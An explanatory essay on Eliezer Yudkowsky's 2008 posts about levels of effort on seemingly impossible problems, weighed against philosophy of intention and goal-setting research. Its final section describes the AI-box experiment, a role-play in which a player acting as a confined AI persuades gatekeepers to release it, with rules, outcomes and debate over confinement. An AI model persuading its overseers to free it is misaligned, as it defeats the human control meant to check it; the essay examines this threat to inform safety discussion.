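# Yudkowsky's "Shut up and do the impossible!" and its companion posts

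## What are these posts, and what levels of effort do they describe?

*Shut up and do the impossible!* is a blog post that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, published on 8 October 2008. It was the last of five posts that month on how to work on problems that seem unsolvable, and it builds on a sixth from 2007. Yudkowsky ranks levels of effort, from a steady wish to improve up to a refusal to settle for anything but the solution, and argues that a person can see the hardest problems only at the highest level.

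### The author, the blog and the book

In 2008 Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit he had helped start, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He had no university degree and did his research outside universities. Keenan (2008), one of his readers, introduced him to newcomers in *How difficult is Artificial Intelligence?* as "an AI researcher who writes at Overcoming Bias" and said he had written hundreds of thousands of words.

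Overcoming Bias was a group blog about systematic errors in reasoning, run by the economist Robin Hanson. In *In What Sense Is "Overcoming Bias" a Good Goal?* (2008), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel quotes the welcome page's question of how to "obtain beliefs closer to reality". The blog's readers had come for advice on thinking, and Yudkowsky gave it to them, drawing many of his examples from his own work on what he called Friendly AI.

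Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean a machine that can improve its own design, and so surpass the people who built it, while still reliably doing what is good for them. Researchers now usually call the work AI alignment. LessWrong, the site where he continued the essays from 2009, has summaries of his 2008 posts that give some of his reasons for thinking the work is hard. People predict other minds by empathy, so they can feel that they know how to build an AI when they have no design that would work. Everyday categories such as "alive" depend on human values, which makes them difficult to specify for a computer. Even a machine that only answered questions would raise many of the same difficulties.

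The earliest of the six posts, *Tsuyoku Naritai!* (Japanese for "I want to become stronger"), dates from 27 March 2007. Yudkowsky published the other five in October 2008. *Trying to Try*, on the difference between attempting a thing and doing it, came out on the 1st, and *Use the Try Harder, Luke*, an invented quarrel between the director and the lead actor of *Star Wars*, on the 2nd. *On Doing the Impossible* followed on the 6th, *Make an Extraordinary Effort* on the 7th and *Shut up and do the impossible!* on the 8th.

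All six belong to a group of essays titled "Challenging the Difficult". The older blog version, listed in Alignment Forum's *Original Sequences*, has fifteen posts. The group was included in the 2015 ebook *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, which drops some of the original posts and adds others, according to GreaterWrong's *Original Sequences*. The book's wording differs slightly from the blog's, but the arguments are the same. "Singularity" becomes "intelligence explosion", the institute appears under its new name, and a "businessman" becomes a "businessperson".

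### Two senses of "impossible"

In *On Doing the Impossible*, Yudkowsky introduces the word "impossible" through his own history with AI. When he first took up the subject, he imagined forty years of work, millions of programmers and an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. In 1998 he wrote a long proposal for a "seed" (self-improving) AI. Brian Atkins, an entrepreneur who later became the institute's founding funder, asked whether a team of reasonable size could build it, and Yudkowsky said no. A year or two later he thought that a small organisation could at least begin on the groundwork. By 2008 he considered that plan entirely wrong, but he had noticed that a year of thinking had made the problem look slightly less impossible. He then began to hear other AI researchers describe as "impossible" problems that now seemed fairly straightforward to him.

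Yudkowsky concluded that people use the word "impossible" in two ways. Some mean that a mathematical proof from stated axioms rules the thing out. Others mean "I can't see any way to do that". All his own uses had been of the second kind.

Proving that something is impossible takes understanding. Physicists understand gears well enough to prove that no collection of them makes a perpetual motion machine, and they know enough about how stars burn to see that building a star from scratch would not be easy. Yudkowsky advises against practising on either problem. He is interested in people who don't understand a field, look for a way to solve a problem in it, find none, and conclude that the problem is impossible. After a year or two of study, they may find one. But people rarely work on what they believe to be impossible, so they never do the study that might have changed their minds.

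Yudkowsky at first left Friendly AI out of his plans because it seemed obviously impossible, and useless, to deceive a superintelligence about the right course of action. Once he reclassified the problem as merely extremely difficult, he had to work on it. Over the years, individual problems came to look less intimidating, but the total amount of work kept growing.

The distinction proves less than the post's title might suggest. For some two thousand years, geometers could not see how to trisect an arbitrary angle with ruler and compass, and in 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that nobody can. Before the 1970s, it seemed about as hopeless for two strangers to agree on a secret while an eavesdropper heard every word they exchanged, but public-key cryptography now does this routinely. Before these problems were settled, people would have said "I can't see any way" about both. The phrase is weak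 evidence that a thing can't be done and no evidence that it can. Yudkowsky also promises that study will help, but only if the student has enough native ability and avoids or gets out of blind alleys. This makes the promise hard to refute, since anyone who studies for years and still sees no route may have failed to meet one of those conditions.

### Wanting to become stronger

The lowest level in the ranking comes from the 2007 post, which Yudkowsky opens with a proverb from his Orthodox Jewish schooling that each generation is to the previous one as donkeys are to men. On the Orthodox view, God gave Moses the whole law at Sinai, so later generations can lose knowledge of it but never add any. Yudkowsky's example is that ancient rabbis allowed people to eat a worm found in an apple because they believed the apple had generated it, and modern rabbis, who know better, may not overrule them.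 He remembers thinking at school that science gains knowledge in every generation, so it must eventually overtake a body of learning that only loses it, wherever the two began.

He calls the attitude he took from this *tsuyoku naritai*. A Go player might say it on deciding to turn professional, after losing an important match, or after becoming the greatest player of all time and still seeing room to improve. He contrasts two students taking a maths test. One double-checks the answers, while the other remarks that no amount of checking can make a person absolutely certain. Both sound humble, but only the student who checks does anything about possible mistakes.

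The post centres on the confession that Orthodox Jews recite every year on Yom Kippur, the Day of Atonement. It runs through the Hebrew alphabet (we have acted shamefully, we have betrayed, we have stolen), and worshippers strike their chests at each word, even at "stolen" if they have stolen nothing all year. The litany does not end with the community promising to do better next year. Yudkowsky sees the same pattern in people who study human irrationality and like to announce that we are all biased and overconfident. He asks them what they plan to do about it.

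Yudkowsky adds an old joke. On Yom Kippur, a rabbi overcome with guilt throws himself down and cries out that he is nothing before God. The cantor does the same. Then the janitor does it too, and the rabbi nudges the cantor and whispers, "Look who thinks he's nothing." Confession has become a mark of status, and Yudkowsky thinks this does practical damage. People who take pride in admitting a flaw become reluctant to give it up, and they resent anyone's plan for correcting it as a claim to superiority. His rule is therefore that nobody should confess to him that they are as flawed as he is without also telling him what they intend to do about it.

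This account of Yom Kippur is lopsided. Rabbi Sacks' *The Most Personal of Festivals* describes the day as one on which people face the worst about themselves in the belief that they can be "better than we are, better than we were", and puts *teshuvah*, the Hebrew word for repentance, at the heart of it. The litany may lack a promise to improve, but the rest of the day is full of such promises. Yudkowsky's criticism still applies to the people he was really talking about, who had borrowed the chest-beating without the repentance.

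### Desperate effort and extraordinary effort

A person can improve every day and still be too weak for the task. *Make an Extraordinary Effort* therefore opens with a swordsmanship manual's claim that a merely "strong" effort usually brings mediocre results, and that anything worthwhile requires effort as if one's life were at stake. Yudkowsky agrees, and remarks that people are convinced they have done their best after the slightest exertion. He calls the stronger kind of effort *isshokenmei*, which he translates as "make a desperate effort". He traces the word to the loyalty a samurai owed in return for his position, and praises Japan for having a compact phrase that parents can say to a child before exams and mean it.

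Under the blog version of the post, a commenter with experience of Japan corrected Yudkowsky, writing that Japanese schools drill the expression into children from nursery age and that it lost any deep meaning long ago. According to the commenter, a parent who uses it before an exam is saying little more than "Try your best," which is the formula Yudkowsky had spent the previous week attacking. Reference works mostly support the correction. Jisho, an online dictionary, lists "very hard" and "for dear life" as senses of the word, along with a historical sense about samurai defending their territory. Wiktionary's entry for *一生懸命* gives a similar origin, in which warriors risked their lives for inherited land, and a usage note on a proverb site lists studying and working as typical occasions for the expression. The correction undermines Yudkowsky's compliment to Japan, but it doesn't affect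 his idea of desperate effort.

Yudkowsky distinguishes two kinds of effort that the manual treats as one. Anyone who can summon willpower for thirty seconds, he says, can lift more than usual. But if the weight is a truck, no amount of straining will raise it, and the person has to do something out of the ordinary, perhaps something that schools don't teach and other people neither expect nor understand. This extraordinary effort means leaving a comfortable routine for difficulties one has no practised way of handling, and sometimes going around the established system.

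Yudkowsky ranks extraordinary effort above desperate effort, and the truck example is the best reason he gives. Straining harder only gets more of what a method can already do, so it is wasted when the method cannot reach the goal at all. His other reason is that Japanese students work harder than American ones, yet Japan does not lead the United States in science, which he attributes to a culture that discourages standing out. This is thin evidence, because the countries differ in far more than their attitude to conformity, but the ranking does not depend on it. One commenter objected that Japan was well ahead on patents per capita, and others replied that patent counts reflect filing habits as much as invention.

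Yudkowsky warns that extraordinary effort is also the more dangerous of the two. People who strain too hard at a weight may tear a muscle or even injure themselves permanently, but a clever idea for moving the truck may blow it up, along with any number of bystanders. He contrasts a businessperson who works desperately to avoid bankruptcy with one who goes to extraordinary lengths for profit to hide an embezzlement. When a friend of his younger brother wanted to change the rules of a well-designed game just because ordinary rules were boring, Yudkowsky told him to break rules only when he had an overwhelmingly good reason, and said that this would bring enough trouble for a lifetime. He grants that keeping things ordinary is often sensible, but objects to treating a single unusual step as an absolute barrier, a habit he thought he saw in people who called work on Friendly AI futile.

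### The four levels in order

The post of 8 October orders the levels and adds a higher one. We can illustrate what each level adds with a doctoral student in mathematics whose supervisor has given her a conjecture that nobody has managed to prove.

Her first attempt fails because her algebra is weak. She could ruefully admit this to her colleagues and do nothing about it. If she wishes to become stronger, she spends the spring learning the algebra, and her next attempt is better, though the conjecture may still be far beyond her.

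So she makes a desperate effort. She gives up her weekends and applies the standard method to case after case as though her life depended on it. Yudkowsky describes this level as a convulsive output of "conventional strength". It will get her everything the standard method can offer, but if that method cannot prove the conjecture, she will exhaust herself without proving it.

An extraordinary effort would be to drop the method and teach herself topology, the study of shapes under continuous deformation, against her supervisor's advice and on a hunch that it is relevant to her problem. Such moves sometimes work, as when László Lovász used topology in 1978 to prove Kneser's conjecture, which is about sorting finite sets into classes and appears unrelated to shapes. They also fail, and she could lose her degree if hers does. Yudkowsky writes that people at this level have to think, and may not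 know whether they are doing the right thing.

If the topology leads nowhere, she can still truthfully say that she made an extraordinary effort. At the fourth level, "Shut up and do the impossible", she no longer has that consolation, because she counts only settling the conjecture as success. Yudkowsky calls this level "an even higher octave of the same thing", but it differs more in aim than in the amount of work. She need not work longer or think of anything stranger. She has to keep in view exactly why every method she knows will fail, and keep looking for one that won't, without assuming that she will find it. Yudkowsky would reserve this for very special occasions, since people who work this way can still lose, and he warns that it hurts.

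## How does setting out to win differ from trying?

Yudkowsky's *Trying to Try* (2008) starts from a line in *The Empire Strikes Back*, where the Jedi master Yoda tells his pupil Luke Skywalker, "Do, or do not. There is no try." Yudkowsky used to think this was stupid, because nobody can simply decide to succeed and no plan is certain to work. He changed his mind when he looked at the goal people adopt when they say "I'll try."

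### What "I will try" promises

Yudkowsky's example is a person who says "I'm going to flip that switch". She means that she will make a plan that should end with the switch flipped, and then carry it out. She isn't claiming that the plan is certain to work, but her goal is a flipped switch, not a 97.2% probability of one.

"I'm going to flip the switch" therefore already leaves room for failure. Yudkowsky argues that if she says "I'm going to try to flip the switch", her goal becomes having a plan that might flip it. He thinks this would make little difference to a self-modifying AI, because it would plan its own planning as carefully as it plans its actions. People tend to lose the requirement that the plan be the best one available.

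Almost any plan meets the goal of trying. The first one that comes to mind will do, and anyone who doubts that it is good enough can invent a worse plan to compare it with. The resources that count as "available" also shrink to whatever a person can spare without inconvenience. Yudkowsky's example is someone who wants to try to make a million dollars and has one dollar left after buying lunch. This person can buy a lottery ticket and say that he did his best with what he had. He never asked what actually making the million would take, which might be three times his life savings.

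A small calculation shows what he loses. Suppose that each plan a person thinks of has a chance of success between 0 and 20%, with every value equally likely, and that she can tell which of her plans is best. One plan gives her a 10% chance on average. The best of *n* plans averages 20% × *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 13.3% for two plans, 16% for four and 18% for nine. She has a reason to keep going to the ninth plan if she wants the switch flipped, but she can stop at the first if she only wants to have tried. More plans of this sort will never get her past 20%. For better odds she needs a different sort of plan, and finding one takes what Yudkowsky calls an extraordinary effort.

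Yudkowsky's argument from grammar is weaker than his psychological one. Holguín and Lederman (2024), in *Trying without fail*, argue that in the most permissive sense of the word, trying to try to do something is trying to do it. They ask what it would be like to try to try to lift a rock with your mind without trying to lift it, and nobody seems able to describe such a case. If they are right, the title of Yudkowsky's post "Trying to Try" doesn't describe a separate, weaker activity. Yudkowsky grants that in ordinary speech "I'm going to" and "I'm going to try to" mean much the same.

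Another part of Holguín and Lederman's paper supports Yudkowsky's distinction better. It describes a chess player facing a much stronger but emotionally fragile friend, who will be devastated to lose and equally devastated to notice that the player isn't making a real effort. The player therefore tries hard to win without wanting or intending to win. Holguín and Lederman explain that people can have reasons for trying that are not reasons for succeeding. Yudkowsky is criticizing someone in a similar position who hasn't noticed it. That person wants to be able to say he tried, and he can say so whether or not the switch moves.

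### When trying is enough

The post ends by telling readers to "Win, or fail" rather than try their best. Several commenters thought this went too far. Stuart Armstrong wrote that he had tried being a historian and failed, then tried being a mathematician and succeeded. He could have given up sleep and every distraction for history, but he thought that would have been dumb. He said a superficial attempt is the right one when something is hard and not very important.

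The calculation above supports him. Suppose that each new plan takes an hour of thought and that the person decides in advance how many to devise. If success is worth a hundred hours to her, she should stop after three or four plans, because the extra chance of success from a fifth would be worth less than an hour. If success is worth ten thousand hours, she should devise forty-four. When someone else made a similar point, another commenter, DanielLC, gave the best reply on Yudkowsky's behalf, which was that a person who knowingly makes a light attempt isn't pretending to do her best and is "just trying the optimal amount". This reply preserves the psychological claim but contradicts the slogan, since it allows a sensible middle course between winning and failing.

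Alan Crowe, writing as a mechanical engineer, objected that he tries things to learn. A second rocket may blow up like the first, but this time he will be recording the data. He added that Yudkowsky, who said he wasn't ready to write any AI code, was denying himself the chance to fail early and find out why. Richard Hollerith answered that urging people to experiment with self-improving AI was highly irresponsible, because a failure could end human life. Both points seem right. Crowe's engineer could fail to get the data, so he isn't trying just to have tried. But he can learn from an explosion only if he survives it, and people might not survive a failure with self-improving AI.

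Nick Tarleton objected that saying "I will do X" without thinking success likely felt to him like overconfidence, and would turn out to have been a lie if he failed. Dagon replied to the post that "going to" can express either a prediction or an intention, and that Yudkowsky had confused the two. Tarleton agreed that this was his complaint. The distinction answers his worry only if listeners know which one is meant. A surgeon who tells a family "I'm going to save her" may sincerely intend to, and still mislead them badly if they take it as a prediction.

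Katja Grace thought that people say "try" to be polite, because announcing that they will achieve something worthwhile seems to place them above everyone who has accepted their own limits. She warned that they may forget they were only being polite.

### From five minutes to the intent to solve

*Trying to Try* leaves open how long a real attempt should last. *Use the Try Harder, Luke*, published the next day, gives a comic answer. In the *Star Wars* film *The Empire Strikes Back*, Luke uses the Force to raise his sunken spaceship from a swamp. When it starts to rise but sinks back, he declares the task impossible and walks off. Yudkowsky invents a quarrel on the set in which the actor, Mark Hamill, refuses to believe that Luke would give up so soon, since the ship has already moved and he is stranded for life without it. Hamill asks for a caption reading "one month later", then for a sunset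 and a sunrise, and finally for five minutes of trying. George Lucas, whom Yudkowsky casts as the director (it was actually Irvin Kershner), replies that audiences won't notice anything odd, because people wouldn't try for five minutes even "if the fate of humanity were at stake".

One commenter pointed out that the joke depends on Luke believing Yoda that the lift is possible. If Luke had waded in and tried to lift the ship with his back, the buoyant end might also have risen a little, and he would have been right to conclude that he could never get the rest out. Partial success is evidence for a method only if the method can be scaled up.

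In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky says that thinking for five minutes by the clock would not be enough either. He imagines people who think Friendly AI is impossible but dutifully agree to the five minutes. They would brainstorm, find that none of their ideas works and say "Oh well", because they only intended to have tried. He asks for an intent to solve the problem, and attaches conditions that are in tension with one another.

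Someone setting out to win must aim at a good solution while keeping in mind every reason she can't have one. Yudkowsky says this creates an "awful tension", and much of the essay is about the ways people escape it. They may give up or seize on a bad solution, as some readers did when they guessed that he had won his AI-box games with tactics that an opponent could defeat by repeating "No". They may also convince themselves that they will succeed, which he forbids as firmly as despair. He says no one should raise an honest estimate of their chances by even "one iota", because people with faith in victory tend to stop working before they have earned it. He also considers settling comfortably for an uncertain chance an escape, because it lets people be certain again, this time of having tried.

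He also argues that keeping the obstacles in view is useful in practice, because someone who can state exactly why a thing is impossible is often close to a solution. The full argument against public-key cryptography, for example, assumes that an eavesdropper could work out in a practical amount of time whatever she could work out in principle. Cryptographers succeeded by dropping that assumption. But stating the obstacle precisely can also lead to a proof of impossibility, as it did with trisecting the angle.

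### Can people intend what they do not expect?

Yudkowsky asks people to intend a solution without expecting one, and some philosophers would say that this is impossible. According to the Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*, it is widely held that an intention requires some sort of belief. In *Intending is Believing*, Marušić and Schwenkler go further and hold that intending to do something is simply believing, on the basis of practical reasoning, that one will do it. If they are right, a person who does not believe she will solve a problem does not intend to solve it.

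The philosopher Donald Davidson's 1978 paper "Intending" gives the best-known counterexample. A man presses hard on his pen to make ten legible carbon copies, but he has no confidence that the pressure is reaching the tenth sheet. If it is, he is surely making ten copies intentionally, and intended to all along. Schwenkler's *Intention as Belief* cites a more everyday case from Michael Bratman, who sees intentions mainly as parts of plans. Someone intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home but doesn't believe she will, perhaps because she knows how often she cycles past without thinking.

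Both examples are easier than Yudkowsky's, because the copier knows how to make copies and the cyclist knows how to stop, while a mathematician with no route to a proof doesn't know what succeeding would involve. Berislav Marušić's book *Evidence and Agency* (2015) deals with harder undertakings, such as running a marathon or quitting smoking. In his view, people who sincerely resolve to do something difficult ought to believe that they will do it, even when, statistically, most people fail, as long as it is up to them. A runner may use the statistics to decide how hard to train, but not to predict whether she will finish.

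Morton and Paul (2019), in *Grit*, reply that this applies to very few of the cases where people need perseverance, because Marušić counts something as up to us only if we will not fail as long as we keep trying. A student starting a doctorate does not know whether she will succeed if she keeps trying, and she can reasonably look for evidence. Yet she may turn down a well-paid job, move across the country and live on a small stipend, and nobody would call her commitment insincere. Morton and Paul conclude that she need only believe success is possible. This is almost exactly the state of mind Yudkowsky describes, and the doctoral student seems a better model for work on unsolved problems than the marathon runner.

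Yudkowsky says that people who believe they will fail won't hold themselves to a high enough standard, but he also says that they must not inflate their estimates. If a careful look at the evidence gives a researcher a 3% chance of success, she ought to believe that she will probably fail. It then seems that she must either deceive herself or give up on the highest level of effort.

Morton and Paul suggest one way out. Someone committed to a goal may reasonably require more evidence than a bystander would before she concludes that it is hopeless, because evidence about a long project rarely supports only one conclusion and reasonable people can differ over how much they need before they change their minds. In a reply, *No Grit without Freedom*, Marušić (2022) objects that such a person has nothing to say when a careers adviser asks why she should succeed where others have failed, since she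 can't answer that she has a policy of being slow to despair. He also notes that the higher threshold applies only to new evidence, so the people with the most room for reasonable perseverance would, oddly, be those who had looked into the matter least before they committed themselves.

Marušić's alternative is closer to Yudkowsky's view. He compares a graduate student who keeps submitting papers to a leading journal with a gambler who keeps playing a slot machine, and supposes that they have the same odds of success. The student can be rational to persist because her efforts help decide the outcome, whereas the gambler can only put in the coin. She treats her past failures as evidence of how hard the task is and responds with new ideas. The same contrast explains what is wrong with buying the lottery ticket in Yudkowsky's example, since the buyer can't help that plan succeed by thinking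 further.

Setting out to win only partly helps a researcher with an unsolved problem, because she controls how well she searches but not whether a solution exists. She can treat a failed method as a difficulty to overcome, but she also needs to ask occasionally whether it is a sign that there is no solution. Yudkowsky's instruction to keep the reasons for failure in view allows for that question, but he doesn't say when the answer should make her stop.

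### Does expecting to fail lower the standard?

Yudkowsky offers no evidence that people who expect to fail demand less of themselves, but others have found some. Morton and Paul argue that many people quit because setbacks have convinced them that more effort won't help, even though they want the goal as much as ever. They cite an experiment by Zachary Estes and Sydney Felker on spatial reasoning tests, in which men usually score higher than women. The gap effectively vanished when the experimenters required everyone to answer every question, because women had been losing points by skipping questions they felt unsure of but could have answered correctly.

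In *On Really Trying*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern collects anecdotes about people who solved problems because they thought a solution existed. George Dantzig arrived late to a statistics class in Berkeley, mistook two famous unsolved problems on the blackboard for homework, and handed in solutions a few days later. In the early 1980s, three players of the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man misunderstood a visitor and believed that others had mastered a set of mazes on which they always lost. The three worked on the mazes for five days straight and found a method nobody had known.

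Such stories are a biased sample, because people don't tell the ones in which a student mistakes an unsolved problem for homework and gets nowhere. They are also awkward for Yudkowsky, who expects false confidence to make people slacken, because the players' mistaken confidence helped them by keeping them at it. The same collection includes a case that points the other way. Whitfield Diffie, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, recalled that he had been convinced that two strangers could not communicate securely, and had persuaded a colleague of it too, but then went back to thinking about the problem.

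Holguín and Lederman describe a company that wants to show its shareholders that nobody can topple its wall. To demonstrate this, an employee who is certain he will fail pushes as hard as he can, but he won't fetch a bulldozer or look for a weak spot. Expecting to fail seems to reduce people's effort less than it narrows their search for a solution, and searching is most of the work on an unsolved problem.

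Preparing for failure can also do harm. Scientific American's *Having a "Plan B" Can Hurt Your Chances of Success* reports that researchers first noticed that people with backup plans put less effort into their goals. Half-hearted people might just make more backup plans, so the researchers ran an experiment, which Pharmacy Times' *Is Having a Backup Plan a Good Idea* describes. Students unscrambled sentences for a reward of free food or time, and the researchers told some of them to think of other ways to get the reward if they did badly. Those students unscrambled fewer sentences, and in a follow-up experiment people with a backup plan wanted the reward less.

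This fits Yudkowsky's warning against consolation prizes. However, Sarah Paul argues in *Plan B* (2022) that people whose evidence is unfavourable should be at most agnostic about their success, and that a plan for what to do if they fail can make it rational for them to strive at all. That benefit matters more than unscrambling a few extra sentences. Someone who would lose her home if her research failed might never begin without a backup plan.

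### What the goal-setting studies show

For decades, psychologists have tested a claim close to Yudkowsky's main one. In 2002 Edwin Locke and Gary Latham reviewed thirty-five years of research on goals, much of it comparing people who had a specific, difficult goal with people told to "do your best". Those with the specific goal performed better, by 0.42 to 0.80 standard deviations across several meta-analyses. At the lower figure, the average person with a specific goal outperforms about 66% of the "do your best" group, and at the higher figure about 79%. Locke and Latham's explanation is much like the argument in *Trying to Try*. They say that "do your best" has no external standard, so people decide for themselves what counts and accept a wide range of results as their best.

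More recent estimates are lower. A 2017 meta-analysis of 141 papers by Tracy Epton and colleagues found that setting a goal improved behaviour by 0.34 standard deviations. It covered many kinds of goal, so it tests whether goals help in general more than whether hard goals work better than "do your best".

The advantage can reverse on tasks that people have yet to learn. In the 1980s, Ruth Kanfer and Phillip Ackerman had US Air Force trainees learn a simulation of air traffic control. Trainees who received a performance target early on did worse than those told to do their best, apparently because watching the target used up attention they needed to learn the task. In 1996, Dawn Winters and Latham gave people a complicated class-scheduling exercise. Those with a hard target for the number of schedules again did worse than those told to do their best, but those with a hard learning goal, to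 discover a certain number of methods, did better than either group. Gerard Seijts, Latham and colleagues later found that players of a business simulation who had a learning goal won almost twice the market share of players who had a market-share goal.

A 2022 meta-analysis of sport by Ollie Williamson and colleagues similarly found that goals about technique or process improved performance by 1.36 standard deviations, while goals about winning improved it by only 0.09. The first figure is implausibly large and rests on few studies, but the difference is hard to ignore when arguing for setting out to win.

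All of these experiments used tasks that people already know how to do. Participants had targets that some of them could reach and a score that showed their progress, whereas Yudkowsky's researcher may work for years without knowing whether she is any closer to a solution. The finding about "do your best" probably still applies to her, because it depends on people grading themselves, and she has even more freedom to do that. The benefit of aiming at the result probably doesn't apply to her daily work, because "solve it" is an outcome goal on a task she has yet to learn, and outcome goals do worst on such tasks. She would do better to spend the week on a learning goal, such as finding out exactly why three known methods fail, and to keep the solution as the test of whether she has finished. Yudkowsky's advice to study the obstacles is closer to this approach than his slogans are.

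Hard goals also tempt people to cheat. In a 2004 study, Maurice Schweitzer, Lisa Ordóñez and Bambi Douma asked students to make words from letters and mark their own work. Students who missed a specific target overstated their scores more often than students told to do their best, especially when they had fallen just short. The experimenters could catch them by checking the words. A researcher who overstates her solution to an open problem may deceive herself first, and others can take years to find the mistake.

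## What does the AI-box experiment show?

Yudkowsky's main example in *Shut up and do the impossible!* is the AI-box experiment, a role-play over text chat. One person plays an AI confined to a computer, and the other plays the gatekeeper, who decides whether to release it. The person playing the AI can't deceive himself about having succeeded, because the gatekeeper has to announce the result.

### The dispute and the rules

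The AI-box experiment grew out of an argument Yudkowsky kept having about machines smarter than their makers. People would suggest sealing such a machine in hardware with a single channel to its programmers, who would let it out once they were convinced it was safe. Yudkowsky would answer that the machine would talk them into releasing it. They would reply that they could always say no, and that they couldn't imagine anything even a superhuman AI could say to change their minds. *AI-Box Experiments*, a mailing-list post of July 2002, presents this exchange as a dialogue that ends with an offer. Yudkowsky would play the AI, the other person could resolve in advance to refuse as firmly as they liked, and he would pay them $10 if they hadn't released him by the end.

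The first two games had only two agreed rules, a minimum of two hours and secrecy about what was said. Yudkowsky wrote the full rules afterwards on his website, and says he had already followed the ones for the AI player. The AI player may promise anything within the story, but may not offer or threaten anything in real life beyond the agreed stake. The gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly and voluntarily, so it doesn't count if the AI player tricks him into typing the words of release, or gets him to accept something in the story that a real AI could use to escape.

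The gatekeeper must keep talking for the agreed time, but he doesn't have to be reasonable. He can refuse to let the AI out without giving a reason, or drop out of character. He can't consult friends or pass the decision to a committee. The AI player decides the result of any test the gatekeeper runs in the story. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, for example, the AI player can declare that he has received one. The gatekeeper settles disputes about the rules. Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree.

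Yudkowsky didn't intend the game to be fair. He wrote that if one player turned out to have no chance of winning, that would be a legitimate answer to the question in dispute.

### The five games

Yudkowsky played the AI in all five of his games. In March 2002 Nathan Russell, playing for $10, let him out. David McFadzean knew about that result but said it didn't prove anything. In July 2002, playing for $20, McFadzean let Yudkowsky out too.

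Yudkowsky never added the other three games to his rules page, but he describes them at the end of the 2008 essay. People had begun to offer him thousands of dollars, in one case $5,000, if he could persuade them to release him. They seemed more curious than sincerely convinced that no AI could persuade them, but the money tempted him, and he played after checking that they could afford to lose. Carl Shulman let him out. Russell Wallace and a player called D. Alex did not, and Yudkowsky stopped playing.

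Yudkowsky explains in the essay that he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose, and that losing wrecked him for that day and the next. In a comment under the post, he adds that he had been practising abilities he didn't think he should practise. He also suspected that the gatekeepers hadn't really understood what they were agreeing to.

### Can a confined AI persuade people to release it?

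A single win, if truthfully reported, refutes the claim that nobody could be persuaded. Yudkowsky gave this as the purpose of the game in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, a reply of 7 July 2002 to a sceptic on the mailing list. People kept telling him they couldn't imagine being convinced, and he wanted to show they were wrong. McFadzean was a good test because he had said this about himself. If a human can do it in a couple of hours of typing, it is hard to see why a much more capable machine could not. The argument doesn't work in reverse, because a gatekeeper who holds out against Yudkowsky may still give in to something cleverer.

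Five games give very little information about how often the AI player would win. Yudkowsky doesn't estimate a rate, but a simple calculation shows how uncertain an estimate would be. Suppose that before the first game every success rate between 0 and 100% seemed equally likely, and that the games were independent and equally hard. After three wins in five, the true rate has a 95% probability of being between about 22% and 88%, and the average estimate is 57%. Based only on the two wins in two games reported on the rules page, the average would be 75%. Neither average would apply to people in general, because the gatekeepers were volunteers with an interest in AI.

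Some readers noticed that both losses came after the stakes went up, and concluded that people can't be persuaded when serious money is at stake. Shulman, who had set out to be indifferent to the money, agreed. He thought Yudkowsky couldn't beat anyone who had a strong reason outside the game to hold out. They may be right, but the results barely support them, because there were only five games. If three wins and two losses fall in random order, both losses land in the last three games 30% of the time. Even if Yudkowsky had won the first two games and lost the last three, a random ordering of those results would produce that split 10% of the time.

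Higher stakes don't obviously make the game more realistic either. A real gatekeeper could lose a great deal by releasing a dangerous AI, but could also gain a great deal by releasing a safe one. A $5,000 bet gives the player only a reason to refuse, and that reason remains even if he comes to think that release would be right in the story. On the other hand, a player with nothing at stake knows that the "AI" is a human who can do no harm once "released". Datawitch (2024) responds to this objection in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, arguing that real gatekeepers would also have a harder job. They would have to hold out full-time against something cleverer than a person, which might be able to escape without their permission.

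In later games between other people, gatekeepers have usually held out, but Datawitch gave in as gatekeeper, and Tuxedage, playing the AI, won one game and then lost two. A commenter on Datawitch's post, who had won as gatekeeper, suggested that people tend not to report such predictable victories, so the published record may exaggerate the AI players' success.

Even a low success rate would matter if the gatekeeper were the only safeguard. If he gave in during 1% of conversations, independently each time, there would be a 63% chance of at least one release in a hundred conversations. But the rules let one person decide alone, and a real laboratory could require several people to agree. Yudkowsky suggests on his page that games could be played with a committee of gatekeepers, but says he doesn't have time to run them. Shulman still favoured confining AIs after letting one out in the game,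 because he thought of confinement as one precaution among several. His view is consistent with all five results, which are much stronger evidence against people's certainty that they could resist than against using confinement at all.

### Can we trust the results?

Yudkowsky has never published the transcripts. In the comments on the 2008 essay, Ron Garret wrote "I defy the data". He complained that the only evidence of a win was the gatekeeper's statement, which the two players could have agreed on beforehand, and called keeping experimental data secret "anathema to science".

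Yudkowsky had defended the secrecy years earlier, in a second reply on the mailing list on 9 July 2002. He didn't want people to read a transcript and say it wouldn't have convinced them. If they didn't know what had happened to the gatekeeper, he argued, they would find it harder to persuade themselves that it couldn't happen to them.

This is a reasonable worry. A person who reads how somebody else lost may conclude that he is safe, without considering that the AI player would have approached him differently. But some of the people who said "I wouldn't have been convinced by that" would be right, and secrecy prevents anyone from finding out which. Secrecy makes the wins more unsettling, but it also prevents readers from checking whether the gatekeeper gave in for a reason that would apply to a real AI.

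A better argument for keeping the conversation private, which Yudkowsky doesn't make in those messages, is that publishing it might change how people play. One of the two players in the 2024 game said the conversation contained a lot they wouldn't want online, and would probably have gone differently if they had expected to publish it. A gatekeeper with an audience also has more reason to refuse, because he won't want strangers to see him lose.

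Yudkowsky pointed out in his reply of 7 July that the gatekeeper has the final say on the rules and has to announce the release himself. The AI player therefore can't cheat without the gatekeeper's consent. This protects against one dishonest player but not against collusion between the two, which was Garret's worry.

Wallace commented under the essay that there had been "no cheap tricks" and that he and Yudkowsky had followed the spirit of the rules as well as the letter. Garret asked how anyone could know that Wallace was telling the truth, or even existed. The more serious limitation is that Wallace never let the AI out, so he can vouch for how Yudkowsky played in one of the losses but not in any of the wins.

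The losses are better evidence against collusion. If Yudkowsky had arranged his wins, he would have had little reason to play two more games for large sums, lose both and say so in public. Three gatekeepers would also have had to keep up the lie. Fraud seems unlikely. More likely, the gatekeepers were honest and gave in for reasons that have little bearing on a real AI.

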